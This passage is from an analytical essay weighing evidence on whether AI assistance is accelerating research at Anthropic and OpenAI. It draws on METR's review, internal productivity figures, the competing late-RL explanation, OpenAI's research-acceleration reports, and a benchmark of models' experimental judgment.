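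Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay quotes a third, whose preferred explanation is given in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that this leaves readers relying on its judgment more than would be ideal. Outsiders can debate the AECI trend, but they can't check most of the reasoning that links it to AI. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, the company said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section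 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That is close to the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's calculation, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and employees can easily overestimate such gains. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research examined an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI helped as much as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked, including time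 spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought that very unlikely at the time.

### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later than OpenAI would explain the acceleration without AI's help. On this account, the industry's break in 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's models improved so much faster after it adopted reasoning that they became the leading models, and their trend became the industry's trend. Anthropic's own doubling, in late 2025, is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data.

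The leading models are not improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. Two such similar changes are unlikely to have entirely different causes.

The timing is a problem for this account. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, and Epoch AI found that its training had brought a large gain. The break came about eight months after the release. Anthropic may have waited that long to scale up RL, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

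METR's finding about compute doesn't settle the question either, because a company can increase its total training compute at a steady rate while moving a growing share of it to RL. METR saw separate figures for pretraining and RL, so it could have noticed such a shift, but the public version doesn't show what it found. dprkay lists RL's share of compute as one possible influence and thinks that share may now be too high to double again.

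The two explanations may also describe different months. METR thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025 and that AI explains most of the faster pace by October 2026. Late-arriving RL could be one of the earlier factors. The disagreement is then about why Anthropic's pace stayed high through 2026. More detailed data could separate the explanations:

| Data | If large-scale RL arrived late | If AI is speeding up research |
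|---|---|---|
| RL compute used for each Anthropic model | Rises sharply in late 2025, and progress slows once the rise ends | Progress stays fast after the rise ends |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed pretraining loss | Keeps falling at the old rate | Falls faster |
| Anthropic's rate of progress in 2027 | Stays level or drops back | Rises again as the models improve |
| Research teams randomly given newer or older models | Improve methods at similar rates | Teams with newer models improve methods faster |

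Pretraining efficiency would be especially informative, because more RL can't reduce the compute needed for pretraining. A fall in pretraining loss is not enough, since a company can lower the loss by spending more. Higher spending could also explain OpenAI's pretraining-loss break of 2026. Hiring could improve pretraining methods too, so the random comparison would be the cleanest test. A company could run one without revealing training secrets.

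### Research speed inside OpenAI

In the September edition of its *Research acceleration* series, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times the human amount. By Cotra's formula, methods would then improve about twice as fast if experiment compute stayed fixed.

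That assumption is generous, because the agents still need a lot of steering. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures of activity.

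The report also shows that when new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model in August, the number of GPUs assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Growth in RL on other models made up about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than GPUs to run them on, a shortage that AI doesn't fix by designing experiments faster.

The November edition, *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks researchers' time, code and experiments alongside OpenAI's capability index. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the edition's main result is that agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

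Naam uses the OpenAI data to argue that benchmarks are a very poor measure of what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating METR's trend gives the best models as of 1 September a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The smaller gaps mentioned earlier, of 33 and 41 times, come from comparing the same models on both measures. Naam attributes the mismatch to benchmark designers needing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the mess of real work.

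The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on the 80% standard. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks researchers give an agent may be impossible. If 15% are, the agent must complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks, which raises the required odds of success from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. On the curve used earlier for the models of early 2026, cutting a task's length to an eighth quadruples the odds, so this alone would cut the horizon to an eighth. At a 50% standard, the same impossible tasks would cut the horizon by less than half.

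OpenAI's result for two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours, while public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. By this measure, real work would still be more than ten times as hard as METR's tasks, but less than a hundred times as hard.

A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, so Naam's stronger claim is that internal horizons are also growing more slowly. But researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI found that they delegated longer and more demanding work as the agents improved. If the tasks within each length category also get harder, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed. OpenAI could find the true growth rate by giving each new model the same sample of its researchers' old requests.

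### A test of AI as a researcher

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, a part of research that faster coding doesn't help with. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same in every run, so a model can't score higher by writing better code. Each run gets 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight tasks, such as choosing pretraining data and modelling human preferences, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

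The main measure is how much experimental compute the model saves compared with an expert. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. This skill would ease the compute limit in the ten-day example, because better-chosen experiments mean fewer days of waiting.

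The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But growth in the final scores has not sped up. Relative to the experts, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

The choice of scale could explain much of the difference. If every doubling of compute adds 0.1 to a score on which the expert gets 1, a model that scores 0.25 is 7.5 doublings behind the expert, and one that scores 0.5 is 5 behind. If model scores also double every 14.6 months, the multiplier doubles 2.5 times while scores rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and 5 times while they rise from 0.5 to 1. Its doubling time drops from 5.8 months to 2.9, even though scores keep doubling every 14.6 months.

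The faster trend could still matter in practice because researchers are short of compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted it into the AI Futures Model, a model for forecasting AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, the conditions in which current models do best.

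TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can pick a problem worth solving, which is the other part of research taste. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But AI could speed up RL considerably without inventing anything like distributional learning, because much of the progress on Atari came from retuning settings and combining known techniques.
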